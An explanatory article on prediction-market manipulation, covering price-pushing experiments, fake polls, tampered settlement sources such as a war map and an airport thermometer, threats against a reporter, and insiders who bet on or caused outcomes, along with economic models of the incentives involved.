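Some markets recovered more than others. Among those with the most trading in the previous 24 hours, the gap after a week was 4.9 points, against 8.1 points in the others. Markets with more traders than the median reversed 33% of the push in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose questions also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, reversed 47%, compared with 23% for those whose questions did not. Only the first difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though all three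 are in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi's model had predicted. Even the busiest markets kept part of the false price.

Correction is slow because it earns little for the risk, as an example from Manifold shows. The site holds reserves of Yes and No shares and adjusts the price so that the product of the two reserves stays constant. If it holds 1,000 of each, the price is 50%, and a manipulator has to spend about 106 Mana to push it to 55%. Someone who is sure that 50% was right can push it back by spending about 95 Mana on 201 No shares. Those shares are worth 100.5 Mana on average, so the expected profit is 5 Mana, which is worth five cents when donated to charity. To earn that profit, the trader has to accept an even chance of losing the whole stake and wait until the question resolves. Traders who dislike risk will buy fewer shares and leave the price between 50% and 55%.

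The other cause of persistence is learning. Rasooly and Rozzi let each trader form a new belief by mixing the market price p with the trader's own estimate π:

new belief = λp + (1 − λ)π

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a trader defers to the market. A trader with an estimate of 40% and a λ of 0.4 believes 44% when the price is 50%, and 46% after a manipulator pushes the price to 55%. Every trader's belief moves by λ times the push. When λ is 1, traders believe whatever the price is, and in the simulations none of the push wears off. This also explains why Metaculus might help, since traders who can see another estimate have less need to defer to the price.

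People outside the market can also trust the price. In June some influencers cited shifting odds in the Los Angeles race as evidence of vote fraud, a few of them in posts the exchanges had sponsored, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026).

Manifold is an unusual place to test this, and Rasooly and Rozzi also left out any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana ($2) to move by 5 points. They therefore mostly studied markets in which traders could earn only pennies by correcting an error. They partly checked whether this mattered after Manifold introduced a currency that users could redeem for dollars. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they moved 110 markets in that currency by 4 points each, at an average cost of $15.72. The Yes group stayed above the No group on each of the six days for which they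 had complete data, and the gap again shrank over time.

Real-money markets that small are common, as the August 2026 count of congressional races on Polymarket showed. The Manifold results are a reasonable guide to how a push to the odds in one of them might fade, but a poorer guide to a market on a presidential race.

### Nine seconds

Kalshi has cited a very different result from its own study of a market on the Los Angeles mayoral primary, where one trader bet more than $1 million on Pratt. The company told Michigan Public that the money had moved the odds for only nine seconds.

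The claim is plausible for a busy market. Professional traders keep standing offers on both sides, and when a large order uses up the sell offers, they can post new ones at the old price within seconds. But Michigan Public's article does not give the size of the move, the number of orders or Kalshi's test for deciding that the price had recovered. The size matters because a 10-cent jump that reversed in nine seconds would be strong evidence that the market resists manipulation, while a half-cent move would mostly show that sellers were waiting. A single trade also has no comparison group, and the trader may simply have thought that Pratt would do well.

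Even if the figure is right, it describes one market in a busy season, and a market's depth can change during a race. Trading on the November winner had reached $51 million on Kalshi and $6.4 million on Polymarket by early June, according to DeFi Rate, but trading on the race was thin in August, in the days before the Median poll.

Rasooly and Rozzi expected a push to last longer in a very large market, because undoing it costs more and other traders may take an expensive trade as a sign that the buyer knows something. Kalshi's result suggests the opposite. Both could be true of different trades, since plenty of traders will sell to a large buyer if they don't think the buyer has special knowledge.

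Older evidence mostly supports Kalshi's position. In a 1998 study that Rasooly and Rozzi discuss, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets on horses chosen at random and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. A 2004 review by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that attempts at manipulation had little visible effect on prices beyond a short transition.

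Economists have also tested manipulation in the laboratory. Rasooly and Rozzi cite eight such studies, the earliest by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter in 2006. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* notes that experiments of this kind have shown that small markets can resist manipulation. However, the subjects are usually students betting on something abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn. A laboratory can also run only a handful of markets, which Rasooly and Rozzi argue makes a small effect hard to detect.

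Racetrack odds should also be harder to move. Horses race repeatedly, so regular bettors probably agree on what the odds should be and will quickly bet when a price looks wrong. Traders on a mayoral runoff three months away don't have that kind of agreement. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, markets were much harder to move when traders agreed with each other.

The early political markets that gave prediction markets their reputation for accuracy also had strict betting limits. On PredictIt, a US site, the limit was $3,500 per market as of 2025, while Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could take individual trades of up to $100 million. Evidence that nobody could move prices when the largest bet was a few thousand dollars is therefore of little use for judging what a rich trader can do now.

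### A large trader in a simulation

Since nobody is likely to spend millions on pushing real markets at random, Bridget Smart and colleagues simulated such a trader. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, computer-generated bettors trade on an election over many rounds. In every round each bettor gets a blurred signal, M, of the candidate's true standing and updates an estimate, V, of what the contract is worth:

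new V = (1 − s)(M − b) + s × old V

Here b is the bettor's bias and s is their stubbornness. On average s is 0.3, so 30% of the error in an estimate remains after one round, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. A bettor with an s of 0.9 would need 22 rounds to reduce the error to a tenth of its original size.

Smart and colleagues then added the large, biased trader, or "whale". The whale moved the price temporarily, and the shift was larger when the whale held a larger share of the money in the market or had a stronger bias. The distortion lasted longer when the other bettors learned slowly or copied the market price, and in those cases the price could also swing back and forth before it settled.

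In 2024, a French national bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and pushed up his odds for a time. Trump went on to win. A bet that large makes the price less accurate if the bettor is biased and more accurate if the bettor is well informed, and other traders cannot easily tell which is the case at the time.

### Why a poll is different from a trade

The field experiment, Kalshi's study and the simulation all concern people who move a price by spending money, whereas a false poll moves it by changing what other people believe. The equation above gives a rough idea of the difference.

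Suppose a convincing fake poll adds 5 points to the signal M that every bettor sees. With an s of 0.3, each bettor's estimate rises by 3.5 points after one round and by about 4.6 after two. The other bettors then push the price up without the faker buying anything, whereas a whale has to keep paying to hold the price up against bettors who can see the candidate's true standing. Once someone exposes the poll, the signal is accurate again and the error fades at the same rate as before. Smart and colleagues did not run this case, but they list shocks to information as a possible extension of their model.

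Real traders do not all see the same poll, and many will discount one from an unknown firm. The 2-cent move in Los Angeles suggests that they discounted this one heavily, because a 12-point lead with a 4.1-point margin of error, taken at face value, would have justified a price far above 65 cents.

A false poll also differs from the random trades on Manifold because it can be exposed. Those trades came with no claim that anyone could check, so the other traders never learned that the price was wrong. This may be why traces of the trades survived for 60 days. A poll has an author, a sample and a method, and a reporter who asks about them can end its effect in an afternoon. The 60-day result therefore does not show how long the effect of a false poll would last.

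Rasooly and Rozzi describe, but did not test, a form of manipulation between the two, in which someone leaves persuasive comments under a market instead of trading in it. They also suspect that a manipulator who made repeated bets of varying size would do better than they did with a single bet, and that a very large bet would do worse because other traders would not find the new price credible.

The timing of a fake poll could matter as much as its credibility. Mark Baldassare, the survey director at the Public Policy Institute of California, told LAist that it was lucky the Median polls came out in August, when few voters were paying attention. In the weeks before an election, the market has much more money to correct a false price, but traders have less time to find out that a poll is fake. Goldberg needed about four days to get a confession from Median, so a similar poll published on the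 last weekend of a campaign could have gone unexposed until after the vote.

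## How have the records that settle bets been falsified?

A falsified record only has to be in place when the oracle checks it, and the market may pay out before anyone notices the change. A fake poll, by contrast, has to persuade traders, and its effect fades once someone exposes it. Bettors tried to get records falsified in the 1910s and 1920s, when syndicates in large American cities took bets on the daily temperature and paid winners according to the government figures in the newspapers. One syndicate in Albany sold 20,000 tickets a day. In St. Louis and other cities, bettors offered weather officials up to $1,000 (about $19,000 today) to change the hourly record, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

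There are three recent cases involving bets on the offshore Polymarket. In one, someone altered a map without permission, and in another, someone very probably tampered with a thermometer. In the third, bettors offered a reporter money and then threatened his life over a news report, but the report never changed.

### The map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Polymarket often uses it to settle bets on territory. In mid-November 2025 Polymarket had nearly 100 open markets on the war, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket*.

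One of these contracts was a bet on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by November 15. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, reproduces the wording of a sister contract with a deadline six days later, and the two probably shared their terms. The sister contract would pay Yes if the ISW map showed any part of one road junction in red, even if Ukraine later recaptured it. A map by the Ukrainian group DeepState would be used only if ISW's was unavailable, and news reports only if both maps were permanently unavailable. The final line excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map".

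On November 15, Russian troops were on the outskirts of the town, and few traders expected them to take it that day. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the possible profit at up to 33,000%. That return implies a price of about 0.3 cents, at which a bet would break even, before other costs, if it had about a one in 330 chance of winning.

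Shortly before the ruling, someone at ISW edited the map to show Russia holding the junction. Polymarket paid the holders of Yes, and by the next morning the Russian advance was gone from the map. About $1.3 million had gone into the market. If that figure is trading volume at face value, as is usual, the total payout was no larger, and little can be inferred about what any one person won.

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) admitted the edit two days later. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), ISW calls the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologizes to the map's readers, but does not mention betting. On November 18, ISW removed a geospatial researcher from its website and from the credits of its daily maps. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW would not confirm this or say whether it had investigated.

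The false edit and the payout are therefore well established, but the motive is an inference. Responsible Statecraft offers no evidence that the editor held contracts or took money from someone who did. The strongest evidence of a financial motive is the edit's place and time. The front line runs for hundreds of miles, and the edit covered a junction on which a contract depended, on the day that contract expired.

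Published accounts disagree about when the map was edited. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the edit showing Russia taking the town at just before 10:48 UTC on November 15 (5:48 a.m. in Washington). ISW dates it to the following night. If 404 Media is right, the false advance stayed on the map all Saturday. ISW's timing seems more likely, since its staff can check their own editing records, though it also makes the institute look less careless.

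A single edit could have triggered payouts on more than one contract. Under the wording that Struct reproduces, a junction that turned red on November 15 had also fallen "by" November 21, even if it later returned to Ukrainian control. The last trades on the November 21 contract priced Yes at 99.9 cents. Only 49 people traded it, for a total of $15,000, and the trading record does not show whether they relied on the false edit or on a real advance later that week.

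The episode also made traders suspicious of other changes to the map. Some pointed to October 29, when ISW showed Russia in control of a railway in the city of Kupiansk just before a contract on it resolved. DeepState and another mapmaker, Liveuamap, did not show that advance. The change could have been a second fraud, but the evidence of fraud is much weaker than for Myrnohrad, and mapmakers working from limited video and conflicting claims often disagree honestly.

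ISW responded by adding a note to its map. While staff are making changes, the note warns readers that adjustments are underway and that the map is not yet that day's official assessment. When staff finish, they replace it with a note that the changes are final. This helps with a different problem, in which a trader treats an honest midday draft as final and ISW revises it by evening.

The note that map changes are final would probably not have stopped the Myrnohrad edit. ISW says someone made the edit at night and colleagues removed it before the next day's work began. The map would normally carry the note at that hour, so the false advance would have looked more official. Someone with permission to redraw the front line may also be able to change the note.

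Polymarket could change the contract to require that the red shading appear on two consecutive final maps. The false advance did not last until the second map, so Yes would have lost under this rule. To beat it, the editor would have had to keep the shading in place for a full working day, where colleagues who draw the same map could see it. The extra day would also have given the contract's exclusion for temporary errors a chance to work. Polymarket paid before ISW had publicly identified the edit as an error, so the exclusion did not help holders of No.

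### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket also lists contracts on each day's highest temperature in Paris. Until April 19, 2026, it settled them on readings from Charles de Gaulle Airport, where Météo-France, the national weather service, runs an automatic station. The temperature there jumped on two evenings that month, by 4°C on April 6 and by 5°C on April 15, and each jump set the high for the day. On April 15, according to Insurance Journal, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before rising to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

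The trader who made $21,398 from a $119 bet had bought No on a contract that the day's high would be 18°C, so any false reading above that level would have won the bet.

Bettors put about $1.4 million into the contracts for the two days, and the total for each day was more than double the usual amount for Paris in April. But the volume is poor evidence of fraud, because a sudden jump in the reading would also attract honest traders.

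The physical evidence is stronger. After its technicians inspected the station and analyzed its data, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. The agency told DL News (*Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*) that the complaint rested partly on physical findings about one of its instruments. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who used to work at Météo-France, noted that humidity at the station fell abruptly at about the time of the second jump. Warming air by 5°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so the drop suggests real heat around the instrument and not just a faulty thermometer. Natural warmth on that scale should have reached other stations nearby, but none recorded it.

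It is much less clear who did it. Michigan Public reports that the winner of the $21,398 had staked about 20 times the account's typical bet and deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. On April 6, a trader with an account less than 30 days old won nearly $14,000 by betting on 21°C and another $2,200 by betting against 18°C. Euronews (2026) describes a trader who made almost €30,000 that day on readings above 21°C, when the consensus forecast was 18°C. This may be a different trader, or one of the figures may be wrong. Euronews also dates the second jump to April 19, probably confusing it with the day Polymarket changed stations.

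The prices the winners paid are a reason to consider them separately. The trader who turned $500 into more than $3,000 paid about 17 cents a contract for a high of 22°C on April 15, while the trader who bet against a high of 18°C paid about half a cent. A high of 22°C would also win the bet against 18°C, so the 22°C contract should never cost more than that bet at the same moment. The two must therefore have bought at different times. The trader who paid 17 cents could have been watching the airport's data and bought when the reading began to climb, without any part in the tampering.

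Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a French weather association suspects a betting scam. In late April the police were still investigating and court officials declined to comment. There are no known arrests. In July, France's gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website, but its *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) gives the company's unlicensed gambling in France as the reason, not the suspected sensor tampering.

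Polymarket switched to Le Bourget four days after the second jump, which may have delayed anyone who knew how to reach the first instrument. The switch would not have prevented the first fraud, because the contracts would still have relied on a single station.

A simpler safeguard than averaging several stations would be to suspend payment whenever the named station differs from its neighbors by more than, say, 3°C, until the weather service has checked the instrument. Both April jumps would probably have triggered a suspension. But the bet against 18°C needed a false reading only a degree or two above the true high, so a careful faker could stay under the limit. A smaller limit would catch more tampering, but it would also delay payment whenever a shower passed over one side of the city.

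### The report from Beit Shemesh

On March 10, 2026, during the war between Israel and Iran, an explosion shook a wooded area about 500 meters from homes in Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported on the paper's live blog that a missile had hit open ground and hurt nobody. Fabian (2026) describes what happened next in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*.

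A Polymarket contract paid out on Yes if Iran carried out a drone, missile or air strike on Israeli soil that day. Intercepted missiles did not count, even if they landed in Israel and caused damage. If nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, No won. The payout therefore depended on whether the object in the woods was a warhead or the remains of an intercepted missile, which few people besides bettors had reason to ask.

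Fabian had good grounds for calling it a missile. Video showed an explosion that Fabian judged far too large for a fragment, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had told Fabian it was a warhead. Bettors holding No pointed out that the IDF's daily report did not mention a strike. That was a reasonable thing to ask about, and the first emails were polite requests for a correction.

After Fabian answered one of these emails, a screenshot of the exchange began to circulate with a forged reply in which Fabian agreed that Israel had intercepted the missile and promised to fix the article. Strangers on X asked whether it was true. The screenshot is the only fabricated evidence in the case. It could have been useful even if the article never changed, because the people trading the contract and voting on its outcome could have believed it.

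A journalist at another outlet then passed on an acquaintance's request to change the report. The acquaintance admitted betting on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Just after midnight on March 15, someone calling himself Haim began sending threats over WhatsApp. He claimed he stood to lose $900,000, offered money for a correction and mentioned Fabian's parents, siblings and neighborhood. A later message gave Fabian 90 minutes to comply. Another caller posed as a lawyer investigating Fabian for market manipulation.

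Fabian went to the police and published the story on March 16. The article about the missile stayed unchanged. He told *The Washington Post* that he was briefly tempted to give in because the detail was so minor, but that the bettors would then have made other demands. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the *Post*'s report as *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026).

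Press accounts put the size of the market anywhere from $200,000 to $23.1 million, partly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| about $200,000 | money still at stake at the end of March 10 | *Washington Post* analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| another $7 million | bets placed while the outcome was in dispute | the same analysis |
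| more than $14 million | total wagered on the March 10 contract when Fabian wrote, around March 16 | Fabian |
| $23.1 million | total bets on the event, in an article published shortly after Fabian's | CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* |

The two largest figures are probably trading volume, the running total of all trades. Trading was still open on March 16, so a few more days of betting may explain part of the gap between them. CTech does not explain its total, which may also include contracts on other dates. The $200,000 figure is lower because it leaves out bets that traders had already closed.

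The first two figures best show why the threats came so late. On the evening of March 10, the whole market had $200,000 at stake. If Haim stood to lose $900,000, at least $700,000 of that was bet after the missile landed. Those late bets were on how holders of Polymarket's voting token would rule, and Fabian's article was evidence in that vote. Two traders stood to win $1.6 million and $1.3 million if the ruling was Yes, and two others stood to win about $400,000 each if it was No.

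As of March 16 the contract had no final ruling, and none of these accounts reports one. Particle's *Prediction Market Bettors Threatened Israeli Reporter Over Iran Strike Story*, a digest of other news coverage, says the IDF later confirmed that nobody had intercepted the missile, but it does not name a spokesperson. When the *Post* asked the IDF late on March 16, a spokesperson had nothing to add. Fabian told CTech that the police knew who had sent the threats, which had stopped after the story came out. CTech mentions no charges.

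Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and promised to give their owners' details to the authorities. The bans punish the traders, but a banned trader can open a new wallet. Those details may matter more, if the company has the names of traders on its anonymous offshore platform.

The wording of related contracts also changed. Struct's copy of a contract on a US or Israeli strike on Iran on March 8 names only "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source. According to CryptoRank (2026), contracts on Iranian strikes that opened on March 17 list official statements by governments and militaries first, then international bodies and a consensus of news reports, and allow three days for confirmation. Nobody has shown that Polymarket changed the wording because of Fabian.

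The new wording might have reduced the pressure on one reporter, because a military press office is harder to frighten. But either source can settle a bet, so news reports would still decide a case that the military left out of its daily report, as it did on March 10. Polymarket also kept the rule that intercepted missiles don't count, which appears in Struct's copy of a contract for March 25. As long as that rule stays, a payout can depend on how a reporter describes debris in a field.

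A better rule would let voters consider only articles as they stood at the deadline. The 48 hours ran out on March 12, three days before Haim's first message. Under this rule, neither a threat nor a correction on March 15 would have helped Haim. The drawback is that voters would also have to ignore honest corrections, and some bettors would lose money on a report that its own author had withdrawn. The rule also would not have prevented the emails of March 10 to 12, though these were more a nuisance than a danger.

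### People who never agreed to settle bets

A contract can name any public source without the permission of the people who run it. ISW told 404 Media that it "emphatically" does not consent to the use of its maps to settle bets. DeepState, whose map was the backup source for the Myrnohrad contract, made a similar complaint ten days after the edit. Polyglobe, a separate tool for Polymarket traders, had begun to overlay DeepState's map on its globe to show which areas would decide each bet. DeepState said that it had never authorized a betting service to use its work, and that it suspected the tool had copied the data or used a free connection meant for military and humanitarian users. The tool's makers apologized and removed the map.

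DeepState got its map removed from Polyglobe by objecting, but this did not stop Polymarket from naming a public web page in its rules. A mapmaker could keep bettors away altogether only by restricting access to the map, which would also cut off the soldiers, aid workers and journalists who rely on it.

The mapmakers, weather services and reporters have to pay to protect records that the exchange uses for free. ISW changed its procedures and apologized to its readers because of an edit that helped a few gamblers. Météo-France had to inspect its station and take the matter to the police. These organizations chose their safeguards for the data's normal uses. A weather station needs protection from storms and birds, and very few people had a reason to heat one before it was possible to bet on its readings.

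The worst harm could fall on people who know nothing about the bet. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the weather readings at Charles de Gaulle to choose runways and set the spacing between aircraft, and crews use them to calculate altitude and fuel. Hallali called a mistake in this data dangerous, though there is no report that the April jumps affected a flight. Insurers also use the station. Hallali's company certifies data for policies that pay automatically when the weather meets a set condition, without proof of a loss. A false reading could trigger those payments too, which might give the faker a second way to profit and lose the insurer money.

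Fabian faced several days of threats and went to a police station in wartime. He speculated to CTech that other reporters may already have changed articles under the same pressure. Such cases would be hard to find, because a reporter who gives in publishes what looks like an ordinary correction, and neither the reporter nor the bettor has any reason to mention the bet. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often this happens.

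An exchange could instead use sources that have agreed to supply data for settling bets. In August 2026 Kalshi announced that it would settle some of its weather contracts on data from The Weather Company, which runs weather.com and the Weather Channel app. Kalshi's weather trading is on pace for $1.1 billion a year, according to *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026). Such a supplier can also agree to guard its instruments, hold back suspicious readings and tell the exchange about corrections before the exchange pays anyone.

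Whether the deal would prevent a fraud like the one suspected in Paris depends on whether The Weather Company compares a station's reading with those of nearby stations before passing it on. The company also benefits from the betting because it will show Kalshi's odds in its app and on its website, so it has a mild interest in keeping disputes quiet. A similar deal would be harder to make for war contracts. ISW objects to the betting itself, so a fee would probably not change its mind, and a newspaper that took money from an exchange would give readers a reason to doubt its reporting.

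## Can bettors make the event itself happen?

Bettors can make an event happen if they have power over it, for example by parking a truck across the Harrow Bridge. An accurate record does not protect a market from this kind of outcome manipulation, which requires no forged memo or bribed clerk.

### Control, inside knowledge and prediction

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the mayor says "toll" in Friday's speech. The mayor controls the outcome. The speechwriter doesn't, but knows on Thursday whether the word is in the text. A trader who has read the mayor's last 50 speeches can only estimate the odds.

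The trader, the speechwriter and the mayor could all buy Yes at 40 cents and win. The trader and the speechwriter both make the price more accurate, although the speechwriter profits from people who couldn't see the text. The mayor's bet, however, gives the mayor a reason to change what happens. If the mayor mentions tolls to win the bet, someone who bought No because the mayor never talks about them loses despite having been right about the mayor's habits.

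An article in the National Law Review on two Kalshi investigations also distinguishes traders who could control an outcome from traders who knew it before its release. Kalshi's own rule is broader and bars anyone with "any influence, directly or indirectly" on an event from trading on it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

Bettors can also have different degrees of control over an event. Mark Moran, a candidate in Virginia's Democratic primary for the US Senate, traded in one Kalshi market on who would run for office this year and another on who would win the nomination. He alone decided whether to run, but voters chose the nominee. Kalshi suspended him for five years and imposed a $6,229.30 penalty.

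### George Santos and the State of the Union

In February 2026, Kalshi users bet millions of dollars on who would attend President Trump's State of the Union address. The day before the speech, former congressman George Santos posted a video promising to be in the gallery, and his odds of attending soared, according to Michigan Public's *DOJ is investigating former congressman George Santos for insider trading on Kalshi* (2026). He did not attend, and said he had watched from an airport. He made more than $17,000 on Kalshi.

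The published accounts disagree about when Santos bet against himself. NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life* reports that he had already bet on his own absence when he posted the video. Benzinga's *George Santos Bet Against His Own State of the Union Attendance* (2026) reports that he changed his bet after his flight was canceled. If the cancellation came first, he was trading on inside knowledge of an outcome he had not chosen, but if he bet first, he stood to gain from missing the speech. NPR's version is probably more reliable because it follows an investigation by Kalshi, which has the times of his trades.

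The CFTC's findings fit a third possibility, that Santos traded both sides. The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* quotes the agency as finding that he held Yes contracts when he posted about what to wear to the speech, and that their price rose within hours.

Someone who controls an event can profit from both a false price and the final ruling. Suppose a trader buys Yes on their own attendance at 40 cents, posts about their outfit and sells at 80 cents, making 40 cents. No now costs about 20 cents, so they buy it, stay home and make another 80 cents. The forger of the bridge memo could profit only from the false price.

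Santos settled with the CFTC on July 31, 2026, without admitting or denying its findings. The case was the agency's first enforcement action for manipulating a prediction market, according to Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026). He agreed to give up the profit, pay a $17,500 penalty and stay off CFTC-registered exchanges for three years. A month later Kalshi banned him for life and fined him $71,356.

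Whether such penalties deter people depends on the chance of getting caught. Someone who must return the profit and pay a fine if caught loses money on average only if that chance exceeds profit ÷ (profit + fine). In the Santos case, that threshold is 50% with the CFTC's penalty alone and about 16% with Kalshi's fine added.

### The teleprompter operator

Gabriel Perez ran President Trump's teleprompter and had advance access to the speeches. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Perez traded on Kalshi's "mention markets", which pay out if the president uses a particular word or phrase, according to a Reuters report by Renshaw. In August the CFTC banned Perez from trading for three years and ordered repayment of $107,539 in profits plus a $65,000 penalty. The agency had reduced the penalty for what it called "exemplary cooperation", according to The Block's *Former White House teleprompter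 operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026).

Perez made money on 39 of 43 contracts, according to ON360's *Ex-White House Teleprompter Operator to Pay $172K Over Kalshi Trump Bets*, an article written with AI assistance. If that count is right, the other four suggest that knowing the script did not give him control over the speech. Trump often departs from the prepared text, so a script is strong evidence of what he will say but does not determine it. An operator could perhaps gain some control by adding a word to the screen, but the case against Perez was about advance access to the scripts.

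By the earlier formula, a $65,000 fine on a $107,539 profit deters only someone who thinks the chance of getting caught is above 62%. Losing a White House job is a further penalty, and for many people a larger one.

### Candidates, a chief executive and thrown objects

Kalshi suspended two candidates for three years each for betting on their own campaigns. Laurie Buckhout was running for Congress in North Carolina as a Republican, and Stephen Cloobeck, who bet $10,000, was running for governor of California. A candidate who bets on winning may not act any differently, because they already want to win, but one who bets on losing or dropping out has a new reason to do so.

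In other cases the person who decided the outcome had no known bet. On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by saying that he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say, then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking, and Web3". Traders had bet roughly $84,000 on the call's wording on Kalshi and Polymarket. Armstrong later described it as a spontaneous joke, and the exchanges did not penalize him. The contracts resolved correctly, because he did say the words, but holders of No lost money because of words he said only to settle the bets.

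A friend with a few hundred dollars bet on "Web3" could have asked for the same favor, and Armstrong would have lost nothing by agreeing. Mention markets are unusually exposed to this kind of manipulation because saying a word takes a second and is legal in itself, and near the end of a call it is normally cheap to bet on a word that nobody has used.

In the summer of 2025, spectators threw sex toys onto the court at several games in the WNBA, the US women's professional basketball league. People promoting a new crypto token claimed responsibility for the stunts, which began as publicity for the token, and Polymarket listed contracts on whether it would happen again. Police made arrests, and the league threatened throwers with a ban of at least a year. There is no good evidence that the throwers held contracts, but once the contracts existed, anyone with a ticket to a game could bet on another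 incident and then cause it, at some risk to the players.

Staged events are hard to detect. The Paris thermometer case left a trace in the humidity data, but a word spoken on a call or a missed flight looks the same whether or not someone did it for money. Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026) warns that exchanges may have to rely on complaints from losing traders, many of whom will wrongly claim that an event was rigged. Neither an exchange nor the CFTC has authority over a basketball game or an election. The people in the known cases mostly bet on their own accounts, and a bettor who used a friend's account would be much harder to find.

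### Two traders who decide the outcome together

In *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), Chakraborty and Das study what happens to prices when the traders decide the result. In their model, two people, Alice and Bob, each receive a private signal of 0 or 1, such as whether they can finish their share of a project on time. Alice trades first, then Bob may trade, and then each casts a vote of 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the two votes. If Bob does not trade, he votes according to his signal. Anyone who trades cares only about money and faces no penalty for lying.

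They trade with an automated market maker that pays people for improving its price. In one version, with amounts scaled to $100, a trader who moves the price from *a* to *b* receives

100 × [(v − a)² − (v − b)²]

where v is the average vote. The price starts at 0.50. If Alice raises it, her payment rises with v, so she will vote 1 whatever her signal was. Bob can work this out from the price. He can vote 1 as well, which makes v equal to 1, or vote 0, which makes it 0.50. Either way he knows the result and can move the price exactly there.

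| Price Alice sets | Bob earns by voting 1 | Bob earns by voting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | $9.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.75 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| 0.80 | $4.00 | $9.00 |

Alice therefore stops at 0.75, the highest price at which Bob is still willing to vote with her. Bob moves the price to 1, and both vote 1 whether or not the project can be finished. She earns $18.75 and he earns $6.25. They coordinate through the price alone, without speaking to each other.

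The price can be honest because Bob might not trade. Suppose Alice thinks an honest Bob has a 75% chance of voting 1. If she were sure he would stay out, she would set the price at 0.875, her true estimate of the average vote, and earn $14.06 on average, compared with $12.50 at the collusive price of 0.75. But if Bob does trade, a price of 0.875 gives him a reason to vote against her, and she loses $14.06. She prefers the collusive price once the chance that Bob will trade exceeds about 5%. In one example with another common payment formula and a less certain Alice, the threshold is 17%. In the honest case, others can also infer what Alice knows from the price, as long as her signal is informative about Bob's.

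The result probably overstates the danger in public markets. In the model, each player controls half the outcome, and the profit comes from a market maker that keeps paying. On Kalshi or Polymarket, the profit would come from other traders, who might stop betting. Each trader's influence also shrinks as more honest people help to decide the event. The model better fits a company's internal market on a launch date, or a small group that rules on disputes while holding bets. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) uses trading fees to reward honest votes in the second case.

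### Payments that don't reward sabotage

Seven years earlier, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied the problem from the point of view of the "principal", the person who pays for the forecast. The principal prefers some outcomes to others, and the forecasters may be able to change how likely each outcome is. A payment rule is "principal-aligned" if no forecaster can earn more by making things worse for the principal.

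Suppose a company asks an employee for the probability r that a product will launch on time, and pays $100 × [1 − (x − r)²], where x is 1 if the launch is on time and 0 if it is late. An employee who can't affect the launch maximizes their expected payment by reporting what they believe. If they believe the probability is 60%, their expected payment is $76. But an employee who can guarantee a delay can forecast 0 and collect $100.

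Adding a $100 bonus for an on-time launch solves the problem. The bonus does not depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still earns the most on average. An employee who honestly forecasts a 60% chance of an on-time launch can now expect $136, while sabotaging the launch still earns $100 and guaranteeing that it is on time earns $200. With two possible outcomes, a payment rule avoids rewarding sabotage only if an honest forecaster's expected payment never falls as the good outcome becomes more likely.

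Paying bonuses becomes expensive with many forecasters. An ordinary market like Alice and Bob's pays each person only for improving on the last price, so the total stays bounded however many people trade. Bonuses add up with each person who receives one. Someone who cuts the price from 0.90 to 0.50 earns $56 if the launch is late and loses $24 if it is on time, so it takes an $80 bonus to remove the temptation to delay it. Anyone might be in that position, so the company may have to offer everyone a bonus. With n forecasters, the worst-case cost can be about n times as high, as *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) also notes.

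A public exchange cannot use this solution because nobody pays a bonus for good outcomes, and every Yes contract has a matching No that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Instead, an exchange has to keep out people who can influence the event, limit their bets or avoid listing contracts that one person can decide.

### Moving the price of Bitcoin

The best-measured case of outcome manipulation involves Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. Dai and colleagues, who first posted their study in June 2026, use a model to explain why people who never dealt with the manipulator lose money.

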